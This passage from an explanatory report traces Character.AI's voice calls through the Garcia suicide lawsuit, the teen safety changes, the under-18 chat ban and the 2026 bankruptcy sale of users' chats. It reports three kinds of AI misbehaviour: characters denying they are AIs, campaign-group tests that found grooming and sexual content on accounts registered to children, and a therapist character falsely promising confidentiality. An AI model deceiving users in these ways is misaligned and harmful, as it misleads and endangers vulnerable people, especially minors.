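No published trial up to late 2026 appears to have tested a voice companion on adolescents. The studies of voice and loneliness described in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* involved older adults. One followed 291 who lived alone, and those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. Another had 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain talk to a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly in the group given an enhanced version of the routine.

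These results offer some support for the claim that a voice can comfort people who live alone. Neither study compared speech with text, so the comfort might have come from the routine or the attention. A short daily exchange with a smart speaker is also very different from an evening on the phone with a character a teenager considers a friend.

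## Lawsuits, the ban on under-18 chats and the bankruptcy, October 2024 to December 2026

Megan Garcia, of Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide on 28 February that year after months of conversations with the service's characters. Garcia's lawyers brought Character Calls into the case, although the feature launched four months after his death and can't have contributed to it.

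### What the first lawsuit said about voice

Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project discuss voice in four short paragraphs of the 93-page complaint, mostly about Character Voice, the one-way feature. They argue that it made customers "feel like they are talking to a real person" and allege "on information and belief" that Sewell used it, a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

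The lawyers acknowledge that two-way calls came after Sewell's death, but describe them as "even more dangerous to minor customers". They argue that a child is unlikely to be able to tell fiction from reality when a character answers in real time, sounds human and convincingly denies being an AI. In The Verge's tests, characters had denied being AIs in typed chats, but the lawyers give no example from a call.

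To win damages for the death, Garcia had to connect it to a fault in the product her son used, and calls were not part of that product. But she also asked for an injunction, a court order requiring the company to change the service to protect other children. Calls were relevant to that request because children could use them by October 2024. They also fitted the lawyers' broader claim that the company deliberately designed its characters to pass for people.

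Calls were weaker evidence about the earlier design, because a feature from June 2024 does little to show whether the app was defective that February. The company could have asked the judge to keep evidence about calls from a jury. The conversations that Associated Press (2026) describes come from screenshots, so the best-known evidence in the case is text.

### The free-speech defence and the settlement

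Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. The company compared its characters' replies to films, songs and video games, and argued that users had a right to receive those replies. Legally, "speech" includes writing, so the argument covered typed chats as well as calls.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to treat a language model's output as speech at that stage of the case. She also let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned faults in the app rather than ideas the characters expressed. Garcia's lawyers could have used that distinction in an argument about voice, because giving Gus, the invented ferry captain, a lifelike voice and a call button is a design decision regardless of what he says.

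Garcia also wanted the court to apply strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it wasn't careless. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes an objection from John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. He argues that strict liability compensates visible harm but may discourage AI systems whose benefits are harder to see. Calls had some such benefits, including cheap language practice, but a court could weigh them against the risks to children without rejecting liability altogether.

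The companies agreed to settle on 7 January 2026, so no jury considered these arguments. The Associated Press reported that they also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents didn't disclose the terms.

Sources differ on when Garcia's case ended. JURIST reported that the court dismissed it after the January agreement and gave the parties 90 days, until early April, to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. In November, Jones (2026) wrote in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the case was "settled and dismissed last month" and linked to a court document. The most likely explanation is that the parties reached an agreement in January and took until October to complete it.

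### Safety changes and outside tests

Character.AI announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024. The company gave users under 18 a separate, more restricted language model and began notifying people who had spent an hour on the app. When it announced the protections, it already faced two lawsuits over its characters' behaviour towards underage users, according to a CBS News report on the Garcia settlement.

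If calls used the same language model as typed chats, the stricter model would also have changed what Gus said aloud to a teenager, but it depended on users giving their real age. The time notice, like other on-screen warnings, was probably easier to miss on a call.

In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published the results of 50 hours of conversations on accounts registered to children. Adult researchers posed as the children. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Some characters imitated living celebrities, with synthetic voices made to sound like them.

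So a child's account could still reach cloned celebrity voices a year and a half after Character Voice opened to everyone. The test doesn't show whether the voices made the conversations more harmful, because the groups sorted results by type of harm, not by whether the character wrote or spoke. Researchers looking for harm may also find it faster than a teenager chatting about a favourite band. Still, such a high rate on accounts the company believed to be children's suggests that the previous December's protections were not working well.

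Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so on 25 November. It also introduced new age checks.

The ban almost certainly covered calls. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes it as a ban on open-ended conversations with chatbots, which would include spoken ones. Users also started calls from a button in the chat window, so a teenager who couldn't open a chat with a character would have had no obvious way to call it.

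Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes criticisms of the ban that US state attorneys general made in an October 2026 court filing. They said that the ban applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, and that those users could get around it. It also did not cover Stories, another feature of the app. And because the company had adopted the ban voluntarily, a new owner could drop it.

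### Kentucky's figures on age

Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the families' settlements became public. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first by a state against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges, according to Jones, that the company failed to obtain verifiable parental consent for children under 13. It also alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

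The case also produced the best public figures on users' ages. The states later wrote, citing Kentucky's complaint, that people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. If the 3 million people who made calls before the general release had the same age mix, around 300,000 of them were minors.

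This is a rough estimate. The figures count accounts rather than people, cover only the United States and include users who never made a call. They also depend on the birth dates users entered. The states argue that weak age checks from 2022 to 2025 probably led the company to record many minors as adults, which would make the true share higher.

### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision. It planned to sell or license nearly everything it owned. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also cited potential litigation liabilities and the demands of dealing with regulators.

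In October 2024, Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google's deal with the company had paid for 18 months of operation that amounted to "a wind down period". They put running costs at $30 million a month. The service's roughly 139,000 subscribers would have brought in about $1.4 million a month, less than 5% of that. The company later reduced its costs by relying on other developers' models, and it lasted 26 months after the Google deal. But the gap between costs and subscription revenue was so wide that high costs could plausibly explain the failure even without the lawsuits.

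Disney made the opening offer for part of the company. It agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Disney didn't buy the app, the brand or users' conversations. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company's formal notice to users, dates the agreement to 13 October, a day after the bankruptcy filing, and mentions a transition services agreement from 18 September, so the two companies were working together before the filing.

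Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November and that Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder the next day. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities in return for the website and apps, the AI models, the brand, nine patents, and users' account information and chats.

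At first the public didn't know who was backing the bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the bidder's role on condition that the company name its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction, which the company had scheduled for 1 December, after raising its bid to more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part was $24.7 million. The two winning bids total about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of investors' valuation of the company in March 2023.

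### The fight over users' chats

The attorneys general had entered the case two days after the filing. Their first court notice set out nine conditions for any buyer, including age checks that don't rely on a self-declared birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats and the removal of characters that pose as therapists or doctors. They also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026) found none of the nine conditions in the company's draft contract (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

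By late November more than 40 states had joined the objections. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) warned that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the chats. According to Giella, the records also link chats to users' profiles and internet addresses, and include the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

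Much of the legal dispute was about the company's privacy policy. American bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal data if the policy in force when the company files for bankruptcy forbids its transfer to an outside buyer. Character.AI said that its policy allowed the transfer. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "opaque" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer.

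The July update may matter less than it seems, because the previous version already allowed the company to disclose information in a sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of news reports, quotes the August 2025 version, under which the company "may disclose certain information" when it sells assets. However, "certain information" is vague and doesn't tell users plainly that a stranger might buy their conversations.

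The attorneys general also claim that the company had told users something different, promising never to sell their personal data (Constantin, 2026). Jones describes a test by two consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A 14-year-old might mistake that improvised line for the company's privacy policy.

The states did win some oversight. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' data. The U.S. Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson to the role in November.

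The company conceded more in its 2 December statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. Adults' accounts would move with the platform so that adult users could keep their characters and chat histories.

That protects children whose ages the company knows, but a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still have their chats transferred. Someone who was 16 when calls launched will be at least 18 when the sale is due to close on about 31 December, and the statement doesn't say whether conversations they had before turning 18 count as an under-18 user's data.

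Deleting the chats may not be enough either. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that people can sometimes extract it. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. There are precedents for going further and ordering a company to destroy its models. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with children's data. Destroying Character.AI's models would remove much of what Smirks and Pangs is paying for, so the court may well prefer narrower conditions.

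### What the sale means for calls

The states' October notice listed the text of conversations and audio calls among the data the company holds, along with any health details users disclosed, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. That wording could refer to transcripts of the calls or to recordings. Transcripts are more likely, because calls probably converted each spoken turn into text before the language model replied. If the company stored that text in a user's chat history, the text would presumably pass to the buyer with the rest of the chats.

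Recordings would be more sensitive than transcripts because a relative or colleague might recognize the voice of someone telling Gus about a panic attack. A recording would also contain enough sound to clone the caller's voice, since Character Voice needed only 10 to 15 seconds.

It is also unclear what will happen to the voices users made. Rijo's summary of the assets doesn't list them separately. The buyer would probably need them, because the company says users will keep their characters, and a character such as Gus depends on the voice his creator chose. But some of these voices imitate real people who may never have agreed to be imitated, and a sale wouldn't give the new owner those people's permission.

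Calls were probably still running in early December 2026. A price tracker listed them on the free and paid plans in November. The company says the platform will continue under its new owner, but it has made no specific promise about calls. Calls depend on outside suppliers such as LiveKit, which carried the audio. The opening bid came with a list of 55 contracts that Smirks and Pangs would take over. If LiveKit's isn't among them, the new owner will need another arrangement to keep calls going.

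The court has scheduled its hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.
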